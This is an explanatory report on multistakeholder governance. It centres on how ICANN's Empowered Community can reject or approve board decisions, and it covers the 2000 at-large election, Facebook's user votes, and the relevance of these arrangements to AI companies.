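# Multistakeholder governance of critical technology organizations: giving outside constituencies formal power, from ICANN to AI companies

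## What it means to give outsiders power over a technology organization

Multistakeholder governance means running an organization with the participation of the groups its decisions affect, such as users, businesses, technical experts, civil society and governments. Usually these groups only advise, but in a few organizations they hold powers that bind the people in charge. One example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), where the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) represents ordinary internet users. In June 2026 ALAC invoked a legal power to cancel a change that ICANN's board had made to the organization's bylaws, objecting that the change would prolong a pause in overdue reviews of ICANN's accountability and security (ALAC, *Rejection Action Petition Notice*, 2026). The power belongs to the Empowered Community, an association of five ICANN bodies including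 ALAC. The attempt failed at an early step (Empowered Community Administration, *Rejection Process Termination Notice*, 2026).

### ICANN and the contract that ended in 2016

Computers on the internet find one another by number. People prefer names, so the domain name system matches names such as example.org to numbers, using databases spread across computers around the world. A single file, the root zone, is at the top of the system. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2014) likened it to an address book for the operators of top-level domains such as .com, .org and .uk. ICANN, a California nonprofit that took over management of the system in 1998, processes changes to that file. It also allocates blocks of numbers to regional registries, which pass them on to internet service providers, distributes the technical parameters that internet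 standards rely on, and coordinates policy for generic domains such as .com. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) prohibit it from regulating online services or their content outside these functions.

Much of this work is clerical, but nearly everyone relies on the same root zone, so whoever controls it decides in practice which top-level domains exist. Domain policy also overlaps with national law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016) lists intellectual property, cybersecurity, privacy and internet freedom among the areas of overlap, and reports that this was increasing governments' interest in ICANN.

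The US government had a special position. Under its contract with ICANN for the IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority) functions, an old name for the technical tasks just described, every change to the root zone needed NTIA's approval, which it never refused. Accounts differ on how much the contract mattered. NTIA called its own part clerical, while DW's *Internet address system goes non-profit* (2016) said the contract had essentially defined how the internet grew for nearly twenty years. The Congressional Research Service gives the most persuasive account, which is that the contract let internet users regard the US government as a "backstop" that would step in if ICANN became insolvent, failed in its duties or fell under the control of a single interest.

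In March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up this role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. A working group of ICANN participants spent more than a year on how to fill the gap this would leave. CCWG-Accountability's *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016) stated that under California law and the bylaws of the time, ICANN's board had the final say over its affairs. The community could hold discussions, but without NTIA it needed a way to enforce the outcome, even if the board objected.

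The group's solution was the Empowered Community, a California association that can appoint and remove ICANN's directors and block some of their decisions. Its five members, called the Decisional Participants, represent the regional number registries, the country-code domains, the generic domains, individual users and governments. When the US contract expired on 1 October 2016, ICANN (2016) told internet users that they would notice no difference. The board's position changed considerably, however, because a single government that could act alone, at least in principle, had been replaced by several bodies with different interests that have to agree with one another before they can stop anything.

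### Boards, bylaws and duties

A board is the group of directors with final authority over an organization. ICANN's board has sixteen voting members, and they, or staff under their direction, exercise all of ICANN's powers except where its founding documents provide otherwise. Bylaws are an organization's internal rules, including who sits on the board, how it votes and who may change the rules. The power to change the rules is especially important to outsiders, because a right that the board can delete on its own gives them little protection. ICANN therefore has a class of Fundamental Bylaws, which the board cannot change without the Empowered Community's approval. These bylaws also protect the existence of the Empowered Community itself.

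A constituency is a defined group outside management that has a collective voice in the organization, such as users, workers, civil society or governments. Its members may be well organized, as the internet number registries are, or barely aware that anyone speaks for them.

Directors normally owe their fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, to the organization, regardless of who chose them. A group that appoints a director therefore does not necessarily control that director's vote, though many people assume it does.

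ICANN is a "nonprofit public-benefit corporation", which in California is a type of nonprofit with no shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's business have both adopted a form with a similar name, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. The directors' duty does not give those people a board seat or a veto.

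### Consultation, trusteeship and formal authority

Organizations often call themselves accountable to the public when they only consult it. Consultation can be thorough. When ICANN's board considers a policy that would substantially affect other people, it must give at least 21 days' notice before adopting it, let people comment and reply to one another's comments, and publish its reasons after deciding, but it can still adopt the policy as originally planned.

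ICANN's 2026 bylaw change shows the difference between consulting outsiders and giving them power. From February to April, ICANN took public comment on a proposal to write the pause in reviews into its bylaws. ALAC submitted a long list of concerns. The committee later complained that few of its recommendations, if any, appeared in the final text, though it conceded that the board had no obligation to adopt them. On 11 May, ICANN (2026) notified the Decisional Participants that they could consider rejecting the amendment. ALAC's objections had not changed much, but with enough support from the other participants it could now have the amendment rejected.

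Some consultation carries more weight than this. When governments give ICANN formal consensus advice, the board has to work with them to try to find a solution both sides can accept, an obligation it owes to no other group. This makes the advice hard to ignore, though it still isn't binding.

Under trusteeship, outsiders, or somebody acting for them, choose people who sit inside the organization and use their own judgment. ICANN's user community, for example, nominates one of the sixteen directors. That director must act in what he or she reasonably believes to be ICANN's best interests, and the bylaws bar directors from serving as representatives of the body that nominated them. The same bylaws also provide for delegates. Each Decisional Participant sends a person to the Empowered Community's administrative group, and that person must act "solely as directed" by the body that sent them.

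There is a good case for trustees, because they can inspect confidential records, hear the other side and change their minds. If every board member arrived with instructions, the board would have little reason to meet. The drawback is that the people trustees are supposed to look after cannot tell them how to vote. ICANN softens this by requiring directors to accept in writing, before they take their seats, that the Empowered Community may remove them at any time and for any reason. How much this disciplines directors depends on whether they believe they might be removed.

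With formal authority, the outside group makes the decision itself and the organization has to comply. The working group wanted this for ICANN. ICANN's *Empowered Community* page describes how the participating bodies organize as an association under California law so that they can legally enforce their powers. If the board ignored a valid decision, the association could sue in any court with jurisdiction over ICANN, and ICANN has agreed in advance not to argue that the association lacks legal standing as a person. Outside groups may also influence a board without any formal rights, through the press or their expertise, while a group that has a veto may never manage to use it.

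### The powers an outside group can hold

ICANN lists nine powers for the Empowered Community, some of them specific to internet infrastructure. Six verbs describe most of these powers and most of those proposed for other organizations. For each one, it helps to ask what happens when the outside group does nothing, because outside groups are often busy, divided or slow.

| Power | What it allows | If the group does nothing |
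|---|---|---|
| Appoint | Put a person on the board | At ICANN, the sitting director stays on |
| Remove | Dismiss one director, or recall the whole board | Directors serve out their terms |
| Approve | Give or withhold consent before a decision takes effect | The decision does not take effect |
| Reject | Cancel a decision the board has already made | The decision stands |
| Inspect | See records, or require an independent audit | Outsiders see only what the organization publishes |
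| Sue | Ask a court or arbitrator to enforce the other powers | A breach may go unanswered |

If outsiders do nothing, a change that needs their approval fails, while a change they can only reject takes effect. In the same month as ALAC's petition, ICANN (2026) held a forum in Seville on some uncontroversial amendments to Fundamental Bylaws. Its lawyer explained that these would take effect only if the Empowered Community approved them, so the board had to wait for support. ALAC's petition concerned an ordinary bylaw, so ALAC had to find support itself.

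The power to appoint directors can be weaker than it sounds. The Empowered Community formally designates every ICANN director except the president, but it must designate whoever the nominating bodies put forward, so those bodies make the real choice. The power to inspect is also limited. Under the working group's proposal, three Decisional Participants acting together could require an independent audit of suspected fraud or gross mismanagement, but the board would only have to consider the auditor's findings, not act on them.

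None of the six powers lets outsiders tell the organization what to do next. The Empowered Community can stop ICANN's board or replace it, but the board still runs ICANN. The Community cannot hire ICANN's president or launch a project, and it exists only to use the powers on its list. Several of its member bodies develop domain-name policy, but through a separate process.

### Legitimacy, capture and paralysis

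The usual reason for giving outsiders such powers is legitimacy, which means that people have good reason to accept a decision even when they would have preferred another. Political scientists distinguish between input, throughput and output legitimacy.

Input legitimacy comes from who takes part. ALAC's petition describes the committee as representing the interests of more than six billion internet users, though it is fair to question whether any committee could. Throughput legitimacy comes from a fair process, in which people get notice, someone reads their comments, and the board gives reasons for its decisions. Output legitimacy comes from results, which at ICANN mainly means keeping names and numbers working. An organization can do well on one and badly on another. Broad participation doesn't guarantee that the root zone will keep working, and a small group of engineers might run it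 well without a mandate from anyone.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies stricter tests from political theory. Accountability in this sense requires that outsiders can see what the organization does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. A good public consultation provides the first two but not the third. It also falls short of the related standard of non-domination, which requires that people have the practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions that affect them. A legal right of rejection would fail this test if no group could ever gather the votes to use it.

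Formal authority also brings the danger of capture, in which a group with narrow interests gains control of a body meant to serve a wider public. Capture was one of the emergencies in which the US government stood ready to step in, and ICANN's bylaws list avoiding it among the organization's core values. Giving outsiders power does not remove the risk, because those who participate may be the ones with the most to gain.

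Paralysis is the inability to decide, or to decide in time, because an organization cannot get consent, a quorum or agreement. At the Seville forum, Alejandra Reynoso, who represents the country-code domains in the Empowered Community's administration, described a committee that monitors ICANN's technical service to domain operators. It has four members and needs all four for a quorum, so one absence can stop it from acting. The remedy was to allow alternates, but this small change also needed the Empowered Community's consent because the committee's membership is written into a Fundamental Bylaw.

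Rules that protect against capture tend to make deadlock more likely. If four of five bodies must agree before anything happens, no single interest can easily take over, but any two can prevent action by not taking part. The core values in ICANN's bylaws include balancing interests, avoiding capture and acting with reasonable speed, and the bylaws state that following all the core values perfectly at once may not be possible.

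### Why the question now arises for AI companies

AI companies' largest decisions, such as how much danger to accept in releasing a new system, affect people who have no vote in them. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials make these choices without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, though support for such standards does not necessarily mean support for public seats on company boards. Rost points out that the most capable systems are governed in practice by the companies' own voluntary commitments. Unlike ICANN, these companies also have shareholders, who have their own claims on how the board is chosen.

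## Deciding who is represented and how their seats are filled

Anyone who wants to give outsiders power over an organization must first choose which outsiders, because the public has no equivalent of a company's shareholder register. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle it, since somebody would first have to decide who may vote.

### Who counts

The best-known answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have an equal part in making it. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), by ten research teams around the world, took roughly this view of ICANN. It concluded that the affected public, at its broadest, includes all users and potential users of the internet. That is a fair description, but it doesn't identify the individuals to be represented. Giving everyone affected an equal part also treats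 a person who would barely notice a decision the same as one whose livelihood depends on it, and the set of affected people changes from one decision to the next.

Counting only users is easier, at least for a service with accounts, because the company already has a list. Some people appear on it twice, though, and some entries are not people. The list also omits people who are affected by the service but never signed up, such as someone whose photographs other people post. At ICANN, "user" could mean someone who has registered a domain name or anyone who has ever typed one. BTW Media, a news site, lists network operators and anyone with an email address among the other groups that might have been given a vote in ICANN's early years.

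A committee that ICANN set up in 2001 to study the question wanted a narrower electorate. A summary on the Politech mailing list described its report as focused on "an identifiable and vested community". According to Pelerin's Slashdot post, *ICANN Board Spurns Democratic Elections*, this meant individual holders of domain names. Such voters would have been easier to check. But the NGO and Academic ICANN Study found that registered voters in Asia and the Pacific were less likely to own a domain than those elsewhere, so the narrower rule would probably have cut that region's electorate the most.

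Requiring expertise narrows the pool of possible representatives from billions of people to a few thousand, and it is a strong criterion for decisions about keeping the root zone running. But knowing how name servers work gives an engineer no special authority on the trademark and competition questions that come with a new top-level domain. Most experts also work for the industry that the organization is supposed to oversee.

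The most pragmatic principle is to include whoever could wreck the arrangement by staying out. In February 2002 ICANN's president argued that the organization's real problem was that such groups had not committed to it. Almost all country-code operators lacked a binding agreement with ICANN, unpaid volunteers ran the root servers without a contract, and governments could take over the whole system. The president described ICANN's creation as a political exercise that began by asking what structure would bring each group in. An organization that leaves such groups out may find that nobody carries out its decisions. But when applied to billions of people, the principle excludes nearly all of them, because one person leaving would not disrupt the organization.

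### ICANN's five Decisional Participants

ICANN has never chosen among these principles. Its five Decisional Participants include operators whose cooperation it needs, specialists, governments, and a committee for everyone else who uses the internet.

| Decisional Participant | Speaks for | Who settles its position | Directors it nominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address Supporting Organization (ASO) | The five regional number registries and the networks they serve | An executive council with one member from each registry | 2 |
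| Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) | Operators of country domains such as .uk | A council, most of whose members the operators elect | 2 |
| Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) | Companies that run or sell generic domains, other businesses, trademark owners, internet providers and noncommercial users | A council in which these groups vote in two houses | 2 |
| At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) | Individual internet users | Fifteen members, ten from regional user organizations and five from ICANN's Nominating Committee | 1, through the wider At-Large Community |
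| Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) | National governments | The member governments, by consensus | 0 |

The bylaws leave each body to write its own procedures for taking a position, and these differ a great deal. In July 2026 the ASO supported two amendments to Fundamental Bylaws. The registries' joint executive council made the decision after finding that the changes would not affect number resources in practice, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews*. The council's five members deal with one another regularly and can reach a decision fairly quickly. The GNSO includes both companies that sell domains and trademark owners who want some of those domains taken away. When it prepared for its new role, it first had to ask who should speak for it (GNSO, 2016). Governments have the hardest task, since their representatives may need instructions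 from home and a formal objection from one of them can prevent consensus.

Each body has one position, however many people it represents. ALAC represents billions of internet users but counts for no more than the ASO. Many people can also influence more than one body. An employee of a domain seller is also an internet user and a citizen of a country, and could in principle influence three of the five bodies.

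Counting by bodies can also reverse the result of counting by heads. Suppose that each of the five bodies had 100 participants, that three favored a proposal by 51 to 49, and that the other two opposed it unanimously. The proposal would have the support of three bodies out of five but only 153 people out of 500. Counting by bodies does protect small groups, however. If ICANN counted heads, the number registries would be outvoted even on number allocation, which they know more about than anyone else.

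### How the board's seats are divided

Board seats are divided differently. The ASO, ccNSO and GNSO each nominate two of the sixteen voting directors, and the At-Large Community nominates one. ICANN's president has a seat automatically. The Nominating Committee, a panel selected by the various ICANN bodies, nominates the other eight. Governments have one of the five positions in the Empowered Community but nominate no directors, and ICANN's bylaws bar national officials from serving as directors. Their committee sends a liaison who may speak at board meetings but not vote. ICANN's two technical advisory committees, on security and on root servers, also send liaisons but have no position in the Empowered Community.

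The Nominating Committee fills half of the board, so its own membership matters as much as the seats that the bodies fill directly. Of its eighteen voting delegates, the GNSO sends seven, ALAC sends five, and six other bodies send one each, including the GAC and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards. Six of the GNSO's seven delegates come from commercial groups and one from consumer and civil society groups. The board appoints the committee's chair, who has no vote. Through ALAC, individual users choose one director directly and hold more than a quarter of the votes on the committee that chooses eight others. Those eight have no particular obligation to users once they take office.

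### Four ways to fill a seat

Appointment by organizations, which fills seven of ICANN's board seats, is cheap and quick. It tends to produce constituency directors (directors chosen by or for a particular outside group) who know the subject, and an organization that chooses badly can choose better next time. The method works well for groups that are already organized. When a group isn't, the seat goes to whichever association claims to speak for it, and the group's members may never have heard of that association.

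A nominating committee can consider the board as a whole. If the board has five lawyers and nobody who understands accounts, the committee can find an accountant. It can also spread seats geographically. ICANN's bylaws require at least one director from each of five regions and allow no more than five from any one region, not counting the president. The usual failing of such committees is that outsiders cannot tell why they chose as they did. BTW Media notes that outsiders may see the criteria and the names of those selected, but not how the candidates compared. Candidates have good reason to want confidentiality, particularly if their employers don't know they have applied. But a committee drawn from insiders can easily keep choosing people insiders already know.

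Direct election is the only one of the four methods that lets people who belong to no committee or association put someone on the board against the wishes of its current members. It works only if enough of these people vote and the organization knows who they are.

Selection by lot, the method used for citizens' assemblies, means drawing names at random from a population, usually with adjustments so that the members match it in age, sex and region. Nobody can campaign for a place, and people who would never stand for office are as likely to be invited as those who would. However, most people who are invited tend to decline, and those who accept are likely to have more free time and interest in the subject. Members usually need teaching before they can decide anything technical. They also don't face re-election, so voters cannot punish them for doing badly.

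### ICANN's election of 2000

ICANN tried direct election once. The original plan gave nine of the nineteen board seats to directors representing individual users (the "At-Large membership"). In November 1999 the board leaned towards an indirect system, in which members would elect a council that would choose the directors. Civil society groups objected strongly at a meeting in Cairo the following March, and the board instead decided that members would elect five directors, one from each region of the world, and appointees would keep the other four seats for the time being.

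Membership was free to anyone with an email address and a postal address that ICANN could verify. Applicants registered online, then activated their membership on the website with a code sent by post. ICANN's board required at least 5,000 members to hold the election. Staff had built a system for fewer than 10,000 registrations, but more than 158,000 people registered. The figures by region come from ICANN (2000) and from ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000).

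| Region | Registered | Activated | Share activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 315 | 40% |
| Asia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,246 | 41% |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,442 | 65% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,548 | 55% |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,632 | 49% |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,183 | 48% |

In October 34,035 people voted, about one in five of those who had registered. An observer from the Carter Center, an American organization that monitors national elections, described the regional differences in *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*. In Africa 130 voters chose a director, while 17,745 did in Asia and the Pacific, so each African vote had about 136 times the weight of a vote in Asia and the Pacific. The election's designers knew that regional seats would make votes unequal to some extent, and expected a later worldwide vote for the remaining four seats to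 balance this.

Registrations surged in Asia, although few people there had heard of ICANN. Between 22 May and 31 July, the number of registered members rose from 338 to 38,931 in Japan and from 41 to 33,670 in China. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study traced the surge to a fear in Japan of losing its only director. An alliance of companies and industry associations, supported by the telecommunications ministry, set up a Japanese-language site explaining how to register, and a banner on Yahoo! Japan directed the public there. Many of the companies emailed their employees asking them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. As Japan pulled ahead, China's network information center apparently organized its own campaign, including a prize draw for a computer.

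Masanobu Katoh, a Fujitsu employee backed by Japanese industry and government, won with 78.4% of the region's vote. The organizers had checked the election rules beforehand and found nothing that prohibited what they were doing. Until shortly before, Japanese employers had regularly told staff how to vote in national elections too, and few people thought it improper.

The surge harmed other candidates before anyone had voted. To get on the ballot without the backing of ICANN's nominating committee, a candidate needed endorsements from 2% of the region's activated members. ICANN set that threshold at 768 in Asia and the Pacific, and Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan had 765. His total would have been enough under the 2% rule, since 2% of the region's 38,246 members is 764.92, but the study could not find out why ICANN had set the threshold three higher. The rush of registrations also overloaded ICANN's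 server, and an unknown number of people gave up trying to join. About 10,000 of the letters containing codes came back undelivered.

Results varied by region. Some candidates in Europe and North America ran openly against the board's policies, and Europe elected Andy Mueller-Maguhn, whom HPCwire (2000) described as a self-employed journalist and consultant. In Europe, 48% of activated members voted, while fewer than a third did in North America, according to CBS News (2000).

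The Carter Center's observer considered the registration process seriously flawed but valid, and the election as a whole largely open and competitive. This verdict was not fully independent, because the observer had helped design the election as a member of ICANN's election committee. The observer also said that the weaknesses in registration made it virtually impossible to assess whether the list of voters was sound.

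### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

ICANN never held the second election. In 2002 its president called the idea "fatally flawed", arguing that the world has no electoral roll and no consistent way to verify identity, and that a self-selected membership invites capture. The president thought governments had a better claim to represent the public and suggested that they choose some of the directors. In March the board rejected further global elections but did not adopt that suggestion. It explained its decision in ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002), which describes the electorate as "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". The board wanted users to take part through existing local internet organizations.

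Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same election. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study proposed that members elect at least as many directors as the supporting organizations, which then elected nine. Klein (2001) argued in *The feasibility of global democracy* that the vote had worked well enough to be worth funding.

ICANN could have fixed some of the faults by buying bigger servers, writing campaign rules and sending letters in more than one alphabet. The missing electoral roll was a real obstacle, and after what had happened in Japan and China the board was right to worry about capture. Its complaint about self-selection is weaker, because the people who take part in ICANN's other bodies mostly select themselves too, and ICANN lets those bodies nominate directors. The board could also have kept some form of user representation with a vote. Instead, under the bylaws that followed,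 the Nominating Committee chose eight of the fifteen voting directors and users had only a non-voting liaison. Users got their single voting seat in October 2010, according to ICANNWiki.

Raúl Echeberría, one of the researchers who called in 2001 for nine elected seats, joined ICANN's board in late 2025. The Goldstein Report records that the Nominating Committee selected him.

### Facebook's user votes

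Unlike ICANN, Facebook had a list of its users and a way to reach every one of them. In 2009, after protests over a change to its terms of service, it promised to put disputed policy changes to a vote. A proposal that attracted more than 7,000 comments would go to a ballot. The result would bind the company if at least 30% of active users voted, and would otherwise be advisory. Users were voting on policies rather than for directors, but the scheme still tested whether people who use a very large service will help govern it.

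Most Facebook users didn't vote. In the last ballot, in December 2012, users voted on a package of changes that included ending the votes. Facebook had more than a billion users by then, so a binding result needed about 300 million voters. About 670,000 took part, less than 0.1% of users. Nearly nine in ten voters opposed the changes, but Facebook adopted them anyway. The company argued that letting 7,000 comments trigger a vote had encouraged people to post many comments rather than useful ones.

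The other 99.9% were not necessarily content. Many probably never noticed the ballot, and anyone who did could see that it had almost no chance of binding the company. The 30% condition had the reasonable aim of stopping a tiny minority from deciding for everyone, but it also meant that every user who didn't vote in effect sided with management. ICANN's election carried the opposite risk because it had no minimum turnout, so 130 people could fill a seat.

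### Nine seats for a billion users

To compare the methods, suppose an online service with a billion users has nine board seats to fill. If the directors represented equal numbers of users, each would represent about 111 million.

If the company filled seats by appointment, it might offer them to consumer federations, a trade union, a digital rights group, an association of business customers and a few governments. Users who belong to none of these, presumably the great majority, would have no say in the choice. A nominating committee could ensure that every continent had a director and that at least one director understood finance. It would probably overlook people without professional contacts or an impressive career, and if it copied ICANN's rules, it would also exclude anyone who could not work in English.

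An election with the same turnout as Facebook's last ballot would attract about 670,000 voters. If each could vote for nine candidates and the nine with the most votes won, just over 335,000 people voting as a bloc, or about one user in 3,000, could fill every seat. A proportional system would be fairer to minorities, because any group with slightly more than a tenth of the votes, or about 67,000 people, would be sure of a director. But users who did not vote would still have no director, even if there were a hundred million of them. Reserving seats for regions would guarantee some geographical spread, but might bring back the unequal vote weights of 2000.

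A lottery would give all billion users the same chance of an invitation, but nine people is a very small sample. A group that makes up 10% of users, or 100 million people, would have a 39% chance of getting no seat at all (0.9 multiplied by itself nine times). In a draw of 150 people, that chance falls to about one in seven million, so a lottery suits a large assembly better than a board. If only one person in twenty accepted, the company would need to send about 180 invitations to fill nine seats, and people who could not spare the time would be left out.

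An election or lottery among a service's users excludes everyone who doesn't use the service, however much it affects them. Appointment and nomination can include those people, but only if whoever makes the selection thinks of them.

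## The powers of ICANN's Empowered Community and the steps for using them

To overrule the board, ICANN's five Decisional Participants must follow the procedures in Annex D of the bylaws, which sets out who must notify whom, by what deadline, and how many participants must support each step. An act of the Empowered Community that departs from the bylaws has no effect.

### The nine powers

ICANN's bylaws give the Community nine powers. Under one of them, ICANN needs the Community's approval to change a Fundamental Bylaw, change its articles of incorporation (the founding document on file with the state of California), or sell all or nearly all of its assets.

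Four of the powers let the Community reject decisions or send them back to the board. It can reject ICANN's budgets and its operating and strategic plans. It can also reject changes to the ordinary bylaws, which ICANN calls standard bylaws, and certain changes to the governance of PTI, the ICANN affiliate that carries out the naming part of the IANA functions. Finally, it can make the board reconsider recommendations the board has turned down from an official review of that naming work, including a recommendation to separate the work from ICANN.

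One power lets the Community appoint and remove individual directors, and another lets it recall the whole board except the president. The last two powers let it challenge the board. It can ask the board to reconsider a decision, begin mediation or start an independent review, and it can enforce its rights in other ways, including in court.

The bylaws deal separately with the right to inspect ICANN's records, which belongs to each participant and not to the Community as a whole.

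### Why some decisions need consent and others stand unless rejected

The Fundamental Bylaws cover ICANN's mission, the makeup of its board, the removal of directors, independent review and the oversight of the IANA functions. They also include Annex D and the article on amendments, so the board cannot make the Community's powers harder to use unless the Community agrees.

The bylaw changes that need the Community's consent are not always the most important ones. In May 2026 the board approved an amendment to the timing of reviews of ICANN's naming work. ICANN had been starting each review five years after the previous one began, which left only about three and a half years to carry out the recommendations. The amendment counted the five years from the previous review's final report instead. ICANN's lawyer called it very simple, but it needed the Community's consent because a Fundamental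 Bylaw covers those reviews. On the same day the board approved the pause in accountability and security reviews that ALAC later opposed. The pause was arguably a bigger change, but it went into an article in which only one section is fundamental, so it would take effect unless the Community rejected it.

There are two defaults because inaction has different consequences for bylaws and budgets. If the participants ignore a proposed change to a Fundamental Bylaw, ICANN keeps the old rule, usually with little harm. But ICANN needs a new budget every year, and if budgets required active consent, three inattentive participants could leave it without one. Changes to Fundamental Bylaws are also much rarer than budgets. At the Seville forum in June 2026, Tripti Sinha, speaking for the board, said it was the third forum on such changes she had taken part in.

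The bylaws keep ICANN running even if the Community rejects a budget. If no budget is in force on the first day of the financial year, the board must adopt a temporary "caretaker" budget, which the chief financial officer draws up on principles fixed in advance. This budget still covers staff, rent, suppliers, planned meetings and the Community's own work. It normally leaves out new offices, new agreements with governments and inessential travel, and it must leave out whatever spending caused the rejection. The Community can therefore delay a single project by rejecting the whole budget. The board may still spend outside the budget on unforeseen costs that ICANN needs to meet to fulfil its mission or its existing legal obligations.

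The IANA functions have a separate budget with its own caretaker rules. If the Community rejects only ICANN's general budget, the revised version cannot change the amount set aside for IANA, so a dispute over travel or new offices should not affect the root zone.

A caretaker budget may be necessary even if the Community does not reject the proposed budget. Staff must submit the draft budget to the board at least 45 days before the financial year begins, but a rejection action can take 70 days. If the board approves a budget late and a participant challenges it, the financial year may start before the Community has decided.

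### How a rejection action works

A rejection action starts when ICANN's secretary notifies the participants. The board voted on the pause in reviews on 3 May 2026, and the secretary, Jeffrey (2026), sent participants the *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Standard Bylaws Amendment* on 11 May.

The participants then have 21 days to object, in this case until 1 June. The Number Resource Organization, which represents the regional number registries, explained in its *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) that any individual could begin an objection by sending a petition to any Decisional Participant. Each participant has its own rules on who may file and how it decides. It must accept or reject the petition within the same 21 days, so a petition filed on the twentieth day leaves it almost no time to meet.

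A participant that accepts a petition must give its reasons. If the petition concerns a budget or a plan, the reasons must include a significant issue that somebody specifically raised during the public comment period. A serious problem that nobody noticed until after the board's vote would not qualify.

If no participant accepts a petition in time, the process ends automatically. A standard bylaw change then takes effect on the 30th day after the notice, and a budget on the 28th. The process ended this way after the ccNSO, the country-code body, proposed changes to its own rules. ICANN staff noted that nobody had petitioned against them by the end of the 21 days.

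A participant that accepts a petition has seven more days to find at least one other participant to support it. ALAC had until the end of 8 June, Los Angeles time. The process stopped because no other participant supported the petition, as the Empowered Community Administration (2026) certified.

If one had, ICANN would have had to organize a community forum within 21 days, by 29 June. The two participants could have asked to hold it at ICANN's next public meeting instead, which extends the deadline if the meeting falls later. ICANN does not allow that extension for budgets because the financial year is approaching.

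The forum is a discussion open to any interested party, without a vote. The participants' delegates in the Empowered Community Administration must moderate it neutrally. Under the bylaws, directors and staff should attend and answer questions, including the chief financial officer if the dispute is about money. This gives the board a chance to settle the matter. If the participants behind the petition agree that the board has dealt with their concern, they can withdraw the petition and end the process.

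Otherwise, each of the five participants has another 21 days (until 20 July in this example) to state in writing whether it supports the rejection, objects to it or abstains. A participant that has not responded by the deadline counts as abstaining, even if it writes later. To cancel a standard bylaw change, at least three participants must support the rejection and no more than one may object. To cancel a budget or a plan, at least four must support the rejection.

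A budget or amendment that the Community rejects is void. The board must consider the Community's explanation when deciding what to do next, but it can approve a new version. If the participants still object, they have to start again with another petition.

When a bylaw change comes solely from the formal policy process of one supporting organization, such as the GNSO, the Community can reject it only if that organization is among the participants supporting the rejection. Otherwise the other four could use the Community to undo a policy they had failed to stop earlier.

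### How an approval action works

An approval action has fewer steps, since nobody has to petition or find a second supporter. The secretary again sends a notice, and ICANN then holds a forum even if the change is uncontroversial.

The forum normally takes place within 30 days of the notice, though the Community's administration can hold it at the next ICANN public meeting instead. On 11 May, Jeffrey (2026) sent notice of two sets of amendments, one setting the new timetable for naming reviews and the other changing the committee that monitors ICANN's naming service. He suggested discussing both at one forum but offered to arrange separate ones. The 30 days would have ended on 10 June, but the Community chose the ICANN meeting in Seville, which ran from 8 to 11 June (Number Resource Organization, 2026), and held the forum on the last day.

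Nobody at the forum opposed the proposal. One participant asked whether letting committee members send alternates might lead to too much rotation. ICANN's lawyer replied that the details were in the committee's charter, which ICANN could adjust without repeating the whole bylaws process.

The participants then had 21 days, until 2 July, to support the changes, object or abstain. Silence again counts as abstention, but here abstentions can block the board's changes, which need support from at least three participants and no more than one objection. The next day the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified that the Community had approved both sets. Under the bylaws, such amendments take effect the day after the secretary receives the notice.

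These periods run in calendar days, so they can include holidays. For an earlier approval action, the Number Resource Organization (2024) calculated that the decision period would end at 11:59 p.m. on New Year's Day 2025, and it raised the possibility of an extension because of the holidays.

### The thresholds

The figures below come from the bylaws as amended in November 2023. ICANN applied the same threshold and decision period to the 2026 approval action. The third column counts both the participant that accepts a petition and those that join it.

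| Action | Board vote beforehand | Participants needed to reach a forum | Participants that must support the action | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a Fundamental Bylaw | 12 of 16 directors | None | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a sale of ICANN's assets | 12 of 16 directors | None | 3 | 1 |
| Reject a change to a standard bylaw | 11 of 16 directors | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reject a budget or plan | Majority of directors present | 2 | 4 | 1 |
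| Start a community independent review | None | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Remove a director nominated by the Nominating Committee | None | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Recall the whole board except the president | None | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The limit on objections matters only when three supporters are enough. In that case, an action succeeds if three participants support it, one objects and one says nothing, but it fails if the silent participant also objects. When four must support an action, only one participant remains to object, so the limit has no effect.

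ICANN's *Rejection Actions vs. Approval Actions*, an explainer for the country-code community, lists three supporters as the general requirement for a rejection. That is correct for standard bylaws, but rejecting a budget or plan takes four. The threshold for budgets is presumably higher because rejecting one would be disruptive even with a caretaker budget in place.

### Removing directors

Directors accept in a letter that the Community may remove them. The letter also contains a conditional resignation, which takes effect automatically once the Community completes the removal procedure. That procedure depends on who nominated the director.

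The steps for removing one of the eight directors nominated by the Nominating Committee resemble those for a rejection action. An individual petitions any Decisional Participant, which has 21 days to accept. Before accepting, the participant must invite the director and the board's chair to discuss the complaint with the petitioner. After accepting, it has seven days to get a second participant's support. ICANN then holds a forum where the director can reply. Nobody from the participants seeking the removal may help moderate the forum. The five participants then have 21 days to decide, and the director leaves if at least three support removal and no more than one objects.

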